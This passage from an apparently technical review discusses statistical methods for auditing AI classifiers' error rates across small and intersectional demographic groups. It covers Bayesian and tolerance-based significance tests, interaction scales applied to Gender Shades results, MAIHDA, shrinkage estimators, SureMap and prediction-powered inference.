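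Each comparison uses four counts: the positive and negative predictions for the group, and those for everyone else. If all four are at least 30, the test uses the usual interval based on the normal approximation. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian model, the Dirichlet–multinomial, whose prior makes every division of the population among the four categories equally likely. Updating this prior with the counts gives the posterior distribution. The evaluator draws many sets of four shares from the posterior and calculates the gap for each set. The middle 95% of these gaps form the interval, and the gap counts as significant if the interval excludes zero.

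The table shows both intervals for four groups in the Adult income data. Each observed gap is the midpoint of its normal interval, and all figures are in percentage points.

| Group | People | Observed gap | Normal interval | Dirichlet–multinomial interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −19.8 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −11.5 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
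| White women over 65 | 210 | −15.3 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −11.4 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The normal-approximation interval for the two girls is about one point wide, which is far too narrow for a group of two. Neither girl had a positive prediction, so the estimated standard error for their group is zero, the same problem that gives the Wald interval zero width. The Bayesian interval is 68 points wide. For the largest group, the two methods almost agree. Ferrara and colleagues also tried an ordinary bootstrap, which gave the two girls the same one-point interval as the normal approximation.

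Models trained on 20 random splits of the Adult data showed a total of 1,159 significant gaps across all groups and splits when the test switched to the normal approximation at a count of one, and 1,097 when it switched at 30. The total hardly changed for switching points of ten or more, so the exact choice of 30 matters little.

The more common practice is to flag every gap above a fixed size, such as ten points. On the COMPAS data, this rule flagged one small group in about half of the 20 splits, while the size-adaptive test consistently found no significant gap. On the Adult data, the rule missed a gap below ten points in a group large enough for the test to detect it.

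The test also shows which groups are too small to judge. If half of all people get an unfavorable decision, a group of ten shows a significant disadvantage only if at least nine members get one. If 90% of all people get one, a group of fewer than 35 cannot show a significant disadvantage, even if every member gets one.

The Bayesian version can flag small groups too often when errors are rare. Its prior has the same effect as adding one error and one correct answer to each group's data, which amounts to assuming a 50% error rate before any data are collected. Suppose the error rate in a large test set is 10%. Three errors in a group of ten would then count as significant, although a group of ten with the same error rate has a 7% chance of at least three errors. In a group of one, a single error would count as significant, and that has a 10% chance of happening. Both chances exceed the 5%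 that the test is meant to allow. A prior based on earlier data would help, and Ferrara and colleagues tested some. Their algorithm also compares each group's p-value with 0.05 separately, so an evaluator with 40 groups still needs one of the corrections above.

### Testing against a tolerance

Significance is also a poor guide to importance when groups are large. With 100,000 people in each group, a gap between error rates of 10% and 10.5% has a p-value of about 0.0002, but few users would notice the difference. Tang and colleagues therefore ask whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, the largest gap acceptable in a given setting. The evaluator has to set this tolerance in advance.

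Their certification test, meant for formal findings, uses empirical likelihood, which weights each observation and measures how far the weights must depart from equality for the weighted data to have a particular gap. If every gap within the tolerance requires a large departure, the data are hard to reconcile with an acceptable system. In large samples, the chance of a false finding is 5% if the true gap equals the tolerance and approaches zero if it is smaller. The test also gives a lower limit for the gap. If that limit is six points, the evaluator can certify a violation of a five-point tolerance but not of an eight-point one. Failing to certify a violation doesn't show that the gap is acceptable; that requires an equivalence test.

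Tang and colleagues also propose two screening tests for early warnings, SEL and ASEL, which produce more false alarms but miss fewer violations. To compare the tests, they simulated audits of 1,000 people in 26 separate groups, about 38 in each. Individual results followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the tolerance was 0.25. Right-or-wrong results with a 10% error rate have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the same tolerance would be 7.5 percentage points. Each method included a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%, and each figure comes from 100 simulated audits.

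| True gaps in all 26 groups | Certification | SEL screening | ASEL screening | Ordinary one-sided t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: chance of any false flag | 0% | 23% | 30% | 0% |
| Equal to the tolerance: chance of any false flag | 5% | 27% | 90% | 3% |
| 0.20 above the tolerance: share of violations found | 12% | 18% | 46% | 9% |
| 0.35 above the tolerance: share of violations found | 62% | 61% | 79% | 59% |
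| 0.60 above the tolerance: share of violations found | 98% | 96% | 98% | 97% |

With 38 people per group, the certification test misses most violations unless they are far above the tolerance. It does only slightly better than the t-test here, but its advantage was larger when the results were skewed. In that case, it found 60% of the violations with gaps 0.10 above the tolerance, and the t-test found 28%. Tang and colleagues didn't simulate right-or-wrong results, which are the usual kind in vision. Their proof that the certification test controls false flags covers only groups that don't overlap.

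ASEL finds more violations, but it also raises an alarm in 30% of audits of a system with no gaps. This is partly because both screening tests split each group at random into two halves and count the difference between the halves as evidence. That difference is unrelated to the gap, so it adds false alarms but no information. According to the formulas of Tang and colleagues, ASEL has a 12.6% false alarm rate for a single large group whose gap equals the tolerance, and a 38% chance of detecting a gap one standard error above the tolerance. An ordinary one-sided test with the same false alarm rate would detect that larger gap 44% of the time. Evaluators who want a more sensitive search can therefore use the certification test with a looser significance level.

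Tang and colleagues also returned to COMPAS and compared how often a high-risk label was correct for African-American and for white defendants. The lower limit for the difference, at 90% confidence, was 2.51 percentage points in favor of African-American defendants. This would violate a one-point tolerance but not a three-point one. Cherian and Candès had found a lower limit of 1.87 points for the same comparison. Tang and colleagues present their higher figure as a stronger result, but they used 2,174 defendants, while Cherian and Candès used 2,525. Their limit is also too high because they treated the rate for white defendants as known when they had estimated it from the same data.

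One analysis found that a high-risk label was correct at least 15 points less often for white women under 25 than on average. This lower limit was calculated separately for each group, without correcting for the number of groups examined. The finding is still credible because Cherian and Candès flagged the same group after making that correction, using a five-point tolerance.

### Significant excess

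The disparity summary in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* is an average of scores for single groups. Each score, called the "significant excess", is the distance from zero to the interval for the group's gap. If the interval runs from *l* to *u*, the score is

max(0, *l*, −*u*).

The score uses the intervals from the size-adaptive test. In the table of Adult groups, the interval for white women over 65 runs from −17.4 to −11.5 points, so their significant excess is 11.5 points. For Black people, it is 9.7 points. The interval for Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 includes zero, so their significant excess is zero, even though their observed gap is almost the same as that of Black people. The evidence for those 12 men is much weaker, but a reader who sees only the scores might conclude that the model treats them like everyone else.

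A real gap can also go undetected when a group is small. In one simulation, a model correctly identified 85% of positive cases in a large reference group and 70% in each of several smaller groups. The 15-point gap was significant in about 9% of runs for groups with five positive cases, about half of runs for groups with 30, and about 95% for groups with 120. In most runs, the smallest groups therefore had a significant excess of zero despite the true 15-point gap.

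The score also depends on test set size. If the observed rates are exactly 85% and 70% and the reference rate is known precisely, the normal approximation gives a significant excess of zero with 30 positive cases, 6.8 points with 120 and 12.2 points with 1,000. A company could therefore improve its score by testing fewer people. Scores from different test sets are hard to compare, and a low average across many small groups may only mean that the evaluator had little data.

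The score doesn't fully solve the multiple-testing problem either, because it uses a separate 95% interval for each group. If 40 groups had no real gaps, about two would still have a positive score on average. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* applies a Benjamini–Hochberg correction when it counts violations, but not when it calculates the score. It recommends publishing the score with the observed gaps, intervals, group sizes and the smallest gap the data could have detected. It also recommends treating a group that scores zero as unresolved.

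## Is a combined group worse off than its separate attributes predict?

A classifier that has higher error rates for women and for people with darker skin will usually have its highest error rate for darker-skinned women, because they belong to both groups. An interaction is the part of a combined group's result that its separate attributes do not predict, so a group can have the highest error rate without one.

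Suppose a classifier gets 2% of lighter men wrong, 6% of darker men and 9% of lighter women. Darker skin adds four percentage points among men, and being a woman adds seven among lighter people, so adding both to the 2% predicts 13% for darker women. If their actual rate is 13%, they are the worst-off group, but there is no interaction. A group can also do worse than predicted without being the worst off. If the rates are 8% for lighter men, 4% for darker men and 5% for lighter women, the prediction for darker women is 4 + 5 − 8 = 1%. An actual rate of 6% would be five points above the prediction but still below the 8% for lighter men.

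### IBM's results on three scales

In Gender Shades, IBM's gender classifier had error rates of 34.7% for darker women, 12.0% for darker men, 7.1% for lighter women and 0.3% for lighter men. Whether darker women fared worse than predicted depends on whether the evaluator combines the separate disadvantages by adding percentage points, multiplying ratios or adding log-odds. The log-odds of an error rate *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), the ratio of errors to correct answers.

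Let *a* be the error rate for darker women, *b* for darker men, *c* for lighter women and *d* for lighter men, and let *L* be the log-odds. The table uses the error counts implied by the percentages Buolamwini and Gebru published: 94 of 271 darker women, 38 of 318 darker men, 21 of 296 lighter women and 1 of 385 lighter men.

| Scale | Interaction | Predicted rate for darker women | Result | 95% interval |
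|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | *a* − *b* − *c* + *d* | 18.8% | +15.9 points | 8.6 to 23.2 |
| Ratios | (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*) | 326% | 0.11 (1 means no interaction) | 0.01 to 0.81 |
| Log-odds | *L*(*a*) − *L*(*b*) − *L*(*c*) + *L*(*d*) | 80% | −2.0 | −4.1 to 0.04 |

The actual error rate of 34.7% is almost twice the rate predicted from differences in percentage points, but less than half the rate predicted from differences in log-odds. The error rate for lighter men is 0.26%, and the rates for darker men and lighter women are 46 and 27 times as high. Multiplying 0.26% by both ratios gives an impossible prediction of more than 100%.

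The ratio and log-odds results depend heavily on the single error among lighter men. The squared standard error of the log-odds interaction is the sum, over the four groups, of 1 divided by the number of errors plus 1 divided by the number of correct answers. That sum is 1.10, and the one error among lighter men contributes 1.00 of it. With two errors in that group, the log-odds interaction would be −1.3, with eight it would be slightly positive, and with none it would be undefined. In percentage points, each additional error would change the interaction by only 0.26.

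The log-odds interval just includes zero, but it relies on an approximation that is poor when a group has a single error. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03. The evidence for a negative interaction in log-odds is borderline, while the positive interaction in percentage points is more than four standard errors from zero.

The result is different for the 437 South African portraits. IBM's classifier misclassified 33.1% of darker women, 5.7% of darker men, none of the 27 lighter women and one of the 64 lighter men. The interaction is +29 points. It would also be positive in log-odds if lighter women were assigned any small error rate below that of lighter men, but the numbers are too small to be sure of this.

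For Face++, the interaction is about +29 points, or +25 if the 6.0% rate for lighter women is a misprint for 9.5%. The observed interaction is positive on all three scales because the error rate was no higher for darker men than for lighter men (0.7% against 0.8%), but far higher for darker women than for lighter women. If an attribute raises the error rate for women but not for men, no change of scale can remove the interaction. But Face++ made only two or three errors in each group of men, so their true rates could differ. Microsoft's interaction is +13 points. It is undefined on the other two scales because the classifier made no errors on lighter men.

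### Which scale answers which question?

Percentage points show how many people a failure affects. IBM's classifier got about 347 of every 1,000 darker women wrong, around 160 more than the additive prediction. Closing the gender gap would prevent about 227 errors per 1,000 darker women, compared with 68 per 1,000 lighter women. Percentage points are therefore the natural choice for judging harm or deciding which group to help first.

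Ratios measure relative disadvantage. IBM's error rate was 27 times as high for women as for men among lighter people, but only 2.9 times as high among darker people. The larger ratio mostly reflects the tiny error rate for lighter men. The result also depends on whether the ratios use error rates or accuracy rates. Multiplying the ratios of IBM's accuracy rates predicts 82% accuracy for darker women, or an 18% error rate, so by that calculation IBM's system did worse on them than predicted.

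Log-odds are useful for checking whether a logistic regression model needs an interaction term. Predictions made on the log-odds scale always convert to rates between 0% and 100%, and measuring accuracy instead of error rate changes only the sign of the interaction.

A large interaction in percentage points can arise even when the system has no separate problem with the combined group. Suppose a classifier gives each face a score, the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, and any score below a threshold produces an error. If the average for lighter men is 2.75 standard deviations above the threshold, their error rate is 0.3%. If darker skin and being a woman each lower the average by one standard deviation, the error rate is 4.0% for darker men and for lighter women, and 22.7% for darker women. Adding the two increases of 3.7 points to the rate for lighter men predicts only 7.7%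 for darker women. The 15-point interaction arises because the same shift in scores moves many more faces below the threshold when the average is already close to it.

### Why interactions need more data

An interaction is a difference between two gaps, so it contains the sampling error of four groups. Let *g*₁ be the gender gap among darker-skinned people and *g*₂ the gap among lighter-skinned people. The main effect of gender is the average of the two gaps, (*g*₁ + *g*₂)/2, and the interaction is *g*₁ − *g*₂. If the groups are independent, the sum and the difference of the gaps have the same variance, so the interaction has twice the standard error of the main effect.

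If *N* people are divided equally among the four groups and individual results have variance σ², each group's rate has variance σ²/(*N*/4). The interaction's variance is the sum of these four variances, 16σ²/*N*, so its standard error is 4σ/√*N*, twice the main effect's 2σ/√*N*. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so an interaction as large as the main effect needs four times the sample for the same power. An interaction half as large needs its standard error cut to a quarter, which takes 16 times the sample.

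*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) treats an interaction half the size of the main effect as a reasonable default. For example, if an effect is 25 in one group and 15 in another, the main effect is the average, 20, and the interaction is the difference, 10. The multiplier of 16 depends on this assumption. With effects of 30 and 10, estimating the interaction takes four times the sample needed for the main effect, and with effects of 40 and 0 it takes the same sample. IBM's gender gaps were 22.7 and 6.8 points, so its main effect (14.8) and interaction (15.9) were about equal.

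In the earlier example, distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 10% one took 430 people per group, or 860 women and men in total. Assuming similar variances, detecting a five-point interaction would take about 3,440 people, and detecting a 2.5-point one about 13,800. With three attributes, the standard error of the three-way interaction is four times that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect would take 16 times the sample.

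Evaluators who look for interactions in a study designed to find main effects will miss most of them and will tend to overestimate the ones they find. Gelman calculates that a study with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. When the estimated interaction is statistically significant, it is on average more than three times the true value. In *The Emergence of Intersectional Disadvantage*, O'Connor, Bright and Bruner propose using simulations to address such problems, because simulations can generate hypotheses with few resources before anyone collects data.

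### What studies of vision systems have found

In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), as in *Gender Shades*, one attribute's effect depended on another. The study tested commercial face detectors on degraded images. The average error measure was 8.5% for people with lighter skin and 9.7% for people with darker skin, which the study gives as a 15% relative increase. Among masculine subjects aged 19 to 45, the increase was 35%. The detectors did significantly worse on darker skin in every combination of age and gender except feminine subjects aged 45 to 64.

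Skin tone therefore had an especially large effect for younger men, whereas in Gender Shades the effect was larger for women. An interaction in one task is thus a poor guide to another. The exception for older women is weaker evidence, because a gap can easily be significant in one group and not in another even when the true gaps are equal. An evaluator has to test the difference between the gaps. The 35% is also a relative increase, so whether younger men stand out as much in percentage points depends on their starting error rate.

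Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, generated artificial faces with attributes they could vary, and compared gender classifiers' answers with those of human annotators. Their main regression assumed that each attribute affects errors independently, but they concede that this can be a poor assumption. Error rates for combinations of skin color and hair length did not follow from the two attributes separately. The gender gap in error rates was fairly steady from young adulthood to middle age, but it varied among children, teenagers and older people. One classifier often labeled young boys and babies as female. They left children and teenagers out of the regression because a single average gender gap would have misdescribed them.

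The result for hair length also makes Gender Shades harder to interpret, because that study did not control for hairstyle. An apparent interaction between skin tone and gender could partly reflect how a classifier treats short hair on darker-skinned people. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might correlate with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

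Evaluators can test for interactions across many groups by comparing two regression models. Herlihy and colleagues describe one model that predicts performance from race and gender separately and another that also includes their combinations. If the larger model fits significantly better, the separate attributes are not enough to predict performance. A non-significant result may only mean that the samples are too small. Herlihy and colleagues give this explanation for why they did not find variation between groups in the share of readmitted patients whom the risk score missed.

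### Dividing variation with MAIHDA

An additive model, which has no interactions, needs 16 parameters to predict the error rates of all 126 combined groups in FairFace. A full model adds 110 interaction terms, most of which would be estimated from very little data. Social epidemiologists developed intersectional MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy) for this situation. It treats the interactions as random deviations from the additive prediction and estimates their variance instead of fitting each one freely.

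As Evans, Borrell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clarifications on the Intersectional MAIHDA Approach*, the analyst fits two models. For person *i* in group *j*, the null model is

*yᵢⱼ* = β₀ + *uⱼ* + *eᵢⱼ*,

where β₀ is an overall average, *uⱼ* is the group's distance from it and *eᵢⱼ* is the person's distance from the group average. If σ*ᵤ*² is the variance between groups and σ*ₑ*² the variance within them, the share of all variation that lies between groups is

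VPC = σ*ᵤ*² / (σ*ᵤ*² + σ*ₑ*²).

This is the variance partition coefficient. The analyst then adds each attribute, such as gender or age band, as a separate predictor. In this main effects model, *uⱼ* becomes the group's distance from its additive prediction. The proportional change in variance is the share of the original variation between groups that the separate attributes account for:

PCV = (σ*ᵤ*² in the null model − σ*ᵤ*² in the main effects model) / σ*ᵤ*² in the null model.

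In published studies, the VPC is usually below 10%, which means people in the same group differ far more than the group averages do. The PCV is usually above 80% and often above 90%, so most of the variation between groups is additive. For right-or-wrong results, researchers often use a logistic version of MAIHDA. Its interactions are in log-odds, so it could give a different answer from the version that uses percentage points.

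PCV can be high even when there is an important interaction. For IBM's four error rates, gender and skin tone separately account for about 90% of the squared distances from the average, despite the interaction of 16 points. The best additive fit spreads the mismatch over all four groups, so it predicts 30.7% for darker women, only four points below their actual rate. The earlier prediction of 18.8% took the other three rates as given and assigned the whole mismatch to darker women. The same data can therefore give an "interaction" of four points in one analysis and 16 in another.

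Critics have questioned whether MAIHDA's deviations count as interactions. Lizotte, Mahendran and colleagues objected that its additive effects do not describe the average person, because the model gives small groups more weight than their share of the population. Suppose an attribute raises an outcome by 2 for people who have a second attribute and by 1 for everyone else, and 70% of people have the second attribute. The average effect is 1.7 across people but 1.5 if all groups count equally. MAIHDA's estimate usually lies between these figures, so each group's deviation depends on the weighting.

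Evans, Leckie and Merlo (2020), in *Multilevel versus Single-Level Regression for the Analysis of Multilevel Information*, accept that the averages differ but deny that the population average is the better reference. An average over people mostly reflects the majority, which intersectional analysis is often meant to avoid. They also built a version of MAIHDA that uses population averages and applied it to data from an earlier study. The two versions' deviations had a correlation of 0.98, and none of the study's conclusions changed. Discrepancies could be larger in other data where group sizes differ greatly. According to Evans and colleagues, the critics later recommended MAIHDA for many groups with small samples. That recommendation concerned the accuracy of its group estimates and left open what the deviations mean.

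Wilkes and Karimi argued in 2024 that MAIHDA is circular because it uses race and gender to define the groups and again to explain differences between them. They saw the high PCV as a warning sign and preferred ordinary regression with interaction terms. Evans and colleagues reply that researchers routinely use a neighborhood's air pollution to account for differences between neighborhoods, and nobody considers this circular. The reply is convincing on the mathematics, since most regression models separate explained from unexplained variation.

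Other limits are harder to dismiss. In simulations, *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality* found that some groups' deviations still appeared significant when they should not have. Bashir (*Social Science & Medicine*, 2026) repeats the objection about weighting and adds that the same pattern of differences can fit several social theories, including some unrelated to intersectionality. He regards MAIHDA as a descriptive tool, and its defenders agree that it does not identify causes.

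### Does intersectionality require an interaction?

In *Evaluating Claims of Intersectionality*, the political scientists Block, Golder and Golder (2023) think intersectionality requires an interaction: "no interaction effect, no intersectionality." They start from the idea that categories such as race and gender are inseparable. If an outcome depends on each category separately, they argue, the claim of inseparability is false for that outcome. Testing this claim requires results for every combination, including the advantaged groups, so an audit that covers only darker women and lighter men cannot test it. They consider an interaction necessary but not sufficient, because two attributes with two categories each can combine in 15 ways, and a theory has to predict the right one.

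The philosophers Bright, Malinsky and Thompson (2016), in *Causally interpreting intersectionality theory*, also hold that some of the theory's characteristic claims are testable. They translate these claims into statements about the causal effects of belonging to several categories at once. Establishing such an effect requires more than finding an interaction in a table of error rates, because differences in hairstyle or lighting could also produce the interaction.

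Kanubala and Valera apply a similar view to machine learning in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*. They use "intersectional discrimination" only for cases where the attributes interact, measured in percentage points, and neither attribute has an average effect. The classifier that accepts only Black men and white women is an example. When the attributes have separate effects and also interact, as in IBM's results, they call the discrimination "compounded". They created artificial loan decisions with known amounts of each type and found that existing measures of intersectional fairness responded much more strongly to additive disadvantages than to interactions.

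Disparity summaries have the same limitation. If IBM's error rate for lighter women had been 23.0% instead of 7.1%, the interaction in percentage points would have been zero, but the difference between the highest and lowest rates would still have been 34.4 points.

Evans and colleagues regard intersectionality as a framework that directs attention to connected systems of disadvantage, not as a hypothesis that one dataset could refute. They therefore reject the idea that its validity depends on finding an interaction. An additive result would mean only that the disadvantages follow a general pattern in that setting. Crenshaw's original article also supports a broad reading. In it, she describes Black women as sometimes suffering the combined effects of race and sex discrimination, and sometimes a distinct form of discrimination that is not the sum of the two.

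The broad reading is also more workable for error rates. Under the rule that Block and colleagues propose, IBM's results would support a claim of extra disadvantage for darker women if errors are measured in percentage points and count against it if they are measured in log-odds, although the classifier misclassified the same 94 women in both cases.

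## Can estimates for small groups draw on data from larger ones?

When a group has only 25 people, a confidence interval based on its own data is often too wide to be useful. An evaluator can narrow it with information from outside the group, such as results for related groups, artificial test cases, or labels from another AI system. This makes estimates more precise on average, but it requires assumptions about the small group, which usually has too little data to check them.

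### How shrinkage works

Shrinkage moves a noisy group estimate towards a value predicted from other groups, and moves it further when the group is smaller. In the simplest version, the prediction is the overall rate, and the new estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × observed rate + (1 − *w*) × predicted rate, where *w* = τ² / (τ² + σ²/*n*).

The standard deviation τ measures how far the groups' true rates typically lie from their predicted rates. The other term, σ²/*n*, is the sampling variance for a group of *n* people.

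Suppose the overall error rate is 8%, true group rates vary around it with a standard deviation of three percentage points, and the system makes five errors on a group of 25 people, a rate of 20%. At an error rate of 8%, the sampling variance is 0.08 × 0.92 / 25 = 0.0029, and τ² is 0.0009. The weight *w* is then 0.23, and the estimate moves from 20% to about 11%. If the group had 400 people and the same 20% error rate, *w* would be 0.83 and the estimate would be about 18%.

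If the assumptions are right, the smaller group's estimate should move a lot. A true rate of 20% would be four standard deviations above the average, so such groups would be very rare. Five errors more likely came from a group with a true rate near 10% and an unlucky sample. Under these assumptions, shrinkage reduces the typical error of an estimate from 5.4 percentage points to 2.6 for groups of 25, and from 1.4 to 1.2 for groups of 400. It also corrects for the bad luck that helps put a group at the bottom of a ranking.

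The evaluator has to estimate τ, usually by subtracting the part due to sampling error from the observed variance between groups, as in the correction for disparity summaries. The sampling variance should come from a rate shared by all groups. If it came from each group's own rate, a group with no errors would have a sampling variance of zero, and its estimated error rate would stay at 0%.

Medical statisticians use the same approach, called shrinkage, for groups of patients in clinical trials. According to *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), regulators' guidance includes it, and evidence from pairs of identical late-stage trials suggests that it can predict results better than standard estimates.

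### A prediction for each combination of attributes

The overall rate is a crude prediction, because it ignores what is known about the group. If women and older people each have error rates three points above the overall 8%, adding the two differences predicts 14% for older women. The estimate for a group of 25 older women with an observed rate of 20% would then be about 15% instead of 11%.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, introduced a model of this kind for measuring intersectional fairness. It is a hierarchical logistic regression, which works in two steps. For group *j*, a regression on the attributes predicts the log-odds of an outcome, and the group's actual log-odds γ*ⱼ* can deviate from that prediction:

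γ*ⱼ* ~ Normal(*c* + β · *sⱼ*, σ₂).

The list *sⱼ* records the group's attributes as ones and zeros, β contains a coefficient for each attribute value, and σ₂ is the typical size of a deviation. Since the model estimates σ₂ from all groups together, the estimate for a small group stays close to the regression, while the estimate for a large group can move away from it. In the model, the deviations follow a normal distribution, so very unusual groups should be rare.

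Foulds and colleagues tested the model on the Adult income data and on COMPAS, the reoffending score. In Adult, the smallest combination of gender and nationality had 963 people, but adding race reduced the smallest group to five. They measured disparity by ε, the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' probabilities of the same outcome. They checked how well each method estimated ε from 1% of the data.

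On Adult, estimates of ε from the raw group rates were off from the reference value by 2.1 on average, and those from the hierarchical model were off by 0.34. Because ε is the logarithm of a ratio, these errors put the ratio off by factors of about 8 and 1.4. On COMPAS, the errors were 0.54 and 0.39, but a Bayesian logistic regression with no deviations for individual groups had a smaller error of 0.21. The reference values were medians of all the models' estimates from the full data, so they partly depended on the models being tested.

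In a separate test, Foulds and colleagues compared predictions with new data in eight settings. The hierarchical model was never the most accurate, but it was the only method that beat the raw rates in all eight.

They also found that the order of the calculations matters. A Bayesian model produces many plausible sets of group rates. Averaging these sets before calculating ε gave good results, while calculating ε for each set and taking the median sometimes gave a value far from the truth. The upward bias of disparity summaries is probably the cause here too.

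### Structured regression

Herlihy and colleagues model the performance measure directly, so their method also works for measures that are not simple right-or-wrong rates. Let *Zₐ* be the observed result for group *a*, σ*ₐ*² its sampling variance, and φ*ₐ* a list of features that describe the group. The method, called structured regression, chooses the coefficients θ₀ and θ that minimize

Σ*ₐ* (θ₀ + θ · φ*ₐ* − *Zₐ*)² / σ*ₐ*² + λ Σ*ⱼ* |θ*ⱼ*|.

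The first term measures how badly the model fits the observed results, and gives less weight to noisy groups. The second term, known as the lasso, penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. In the diabetes records, the features include ten indicators for single attribute values, such as being Hispanic, and 32 for combinations of race, age and gender. A coefficient for an age band can improve the fit for eight groups, while a coefficient for one combination can improve it for only one. The penalty therefore favors explanations that several groups share, but allows a group to have its own coefficient if the data justify it.

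The method returns the raw results when λ is zero and gives every group the same estimate when λ is very large. Herlihy and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. They also added seven non-demographic features, such as patients' earlier hospital visits.

To test the method, the researchers treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population and drew 20 samples of 5,000 each. Structured regression was much more accurate than the raw results, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. But two simple shrinkage formulas were almost as accurate, so most of the improvement did not require the more elaborate model.

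The penalty deliberately biases the estimates, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. Herlihy and colleagues first use the lasso to select features, then fit a second regression that penalizes only the features the lasso did not select. They bootstrap this second model's residuals to get the interval. Its coverage was close to the stated level, and the intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. A 20% reduction is modest, about what an evaluator would get from collecting 56% more data.

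They also used the goodness-of-fit test that can reveal interactions, comparing smaller regression models with larger ones. Adding race, age and gender improved the fit for accuracy and the false positive rate, even after the model had accounted for clinical differences between patients.

A second case shows that such a test can mislead when each person contributes several samples. Herlihy and colleagues analyzed the errors of five commercial speech recognition systems on 4,282 audio clips from 105 people. When they treated the clips as independent, they found an interaction between race and gender, with p-values below 0.001. When they averaged each speaker's clips, race and gender still had separate effects, but the interaction was no longer significant. The same problem is likely to arise when a vision system is tested on several photographs per person.

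### SureMap and data from other customers

Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, divide each group's true rate into several random effects. For sex *s* and age band *a*, the model is

μ = θ + τ₀*z* + τ_sex *zₛ* + τ_age *zₐ* + τ_both *zₛₐ*.

Each *z* is sampled from a standard normal distribution. All groups share the first *z*, groups of the same sex share *zₛ*, groups of the same age share *zₐ*, and each combination has its own *zₛₐ*. The τ values set the size of these effects. If τ_age is large and τ_both is small, the estimate for older women draws heavily on the results for older men. If τ_both is large, each estimate stays close to the group's own result. Three attributes require only eight τ values, however many groups there are.

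SureMap chooses the τ values that minimize Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates the average squared error without requiring the true rates. The formula sums two penalties, one for moving the estimates far from the observed results and one for following those results so closely that the estimates reproduce their noise.

The method assumes that individual results have the same variance in every group. This is doubtful when each result is either right or wrong, because the variance is then about 0.02 at an error rate of 2% and 0.21 at 30%. Using a shared value can make the result for a group with a high error rate look more precise than it is.

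Khodak and colleagues tested SureMap on hospital records, the Adult data and speech recordings. It was significantly more accurate than the other methods on the first two, with the largest gains in small groups. On speech, it did about as well as a simple shrinkage formula. They did not score groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data because they had no reliable true values for those groups, so the tests can't show how well the method works for the rarest combinations.

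SureMap can also combine results from several customers of the same AI company. Each customer shares only its group averages and group sizes, which the method uses to set θ, the starting prediction for each group. In one test, Khodak and colleagues trained an income model on Californian census data and evaluated it in the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. With a 10% sample, pooling the results roughly halved the average error in a typical state and improved the estimates in 48 of the 50 places. Customers of a face recognition company could also pool their results if they define the groups the same way.

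### Creating test cases for sparse groups

3S, a method from van Breugel and colleagues, trains a generative model on all the test data, uses it to create many artificial members of a small group, and tests the system on them. The generative model learns relationships from everyone in the data, such as how income varies with education, and applies them to the small group.

They tested 3S on tables of medical and financial data. For groups defined by two attributes, the average error of the performance estimates was 11.9 with artificial data and 20.3 with the real test data alone, apparently in percentage points. They built uncertainty intervals by training five or ten generative models separately and taking the average of their results plus or minus two standard deviations. These intervals were narrower than bootstrap intervals from the real data and contained the true value more often.

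However, 10,000 artificial people do not provide as much evidence as 10,000 real ones. If the test set contains six older Hispanic women, every generative model learns about that group from the same six people. The models may therefore all make the same error, which the spread of their results would not reveal. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that the method may fail when there are only a handful of real samples.

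This would be harder with photographs. The artificial images would have to reproduce whatever makes the vision system fail on real members of the group, such as how a camera renders dark skin in poor light. If the images are too clean, the system will appear to work better than it does.

### A few human labels and many machine labels

Sometimes an evaluator has plenty of images from a group but can't afford to have people check them all. Prediction-powered inference uses another AI system to label every image and a small human-checked sample to correct its mistakes. In the version that *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives, the estimate is

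λ × (average machine label on unchecked images) + average of (human label − λ × machine label) on checked images.

Suppose people check 50 images from a group and leave another 1,000 unchecked. The machine labels 6% of the unchecked images as errors by the vision system. Among the checked images, the machine labels two as errors and people label five, so the machine's rate is six percentage points too low. With λ = 1, the corrected estimate is 6% + 6% = 12%. The correction removes the machine's average bias for any λ fixed in advance.

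The gain depends on how well the machine labels track the human ones. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, show that the best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of labels. If the pool is large, 50 human labels give the same precision as about 139 used alone when ρ is 0.8, and about 60 when ρ is 0.4. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method under this name, gives an example with galaxy images. Showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with the method and 449 without it.

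An evaluator can use the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to calculate beforehand how many human labels are needed. If the machine labels are uninformative, these become the ordinary sample size formulas. According to the same paper, treating machine labels as human labels leads to too many false findings.

The images that people check must also be a random sample from the group, or a sample with known selection probabilities. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated a biased sample of rated chatbot answers by making answers that users had rejected about twice as likely to be selected. The estimates stayed biased however large the sample was, and the 95% intervals contained the true value well below 95% of the time. Prediction-powered inference does not solve this problem,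 because its correction comes from the same biased sample.

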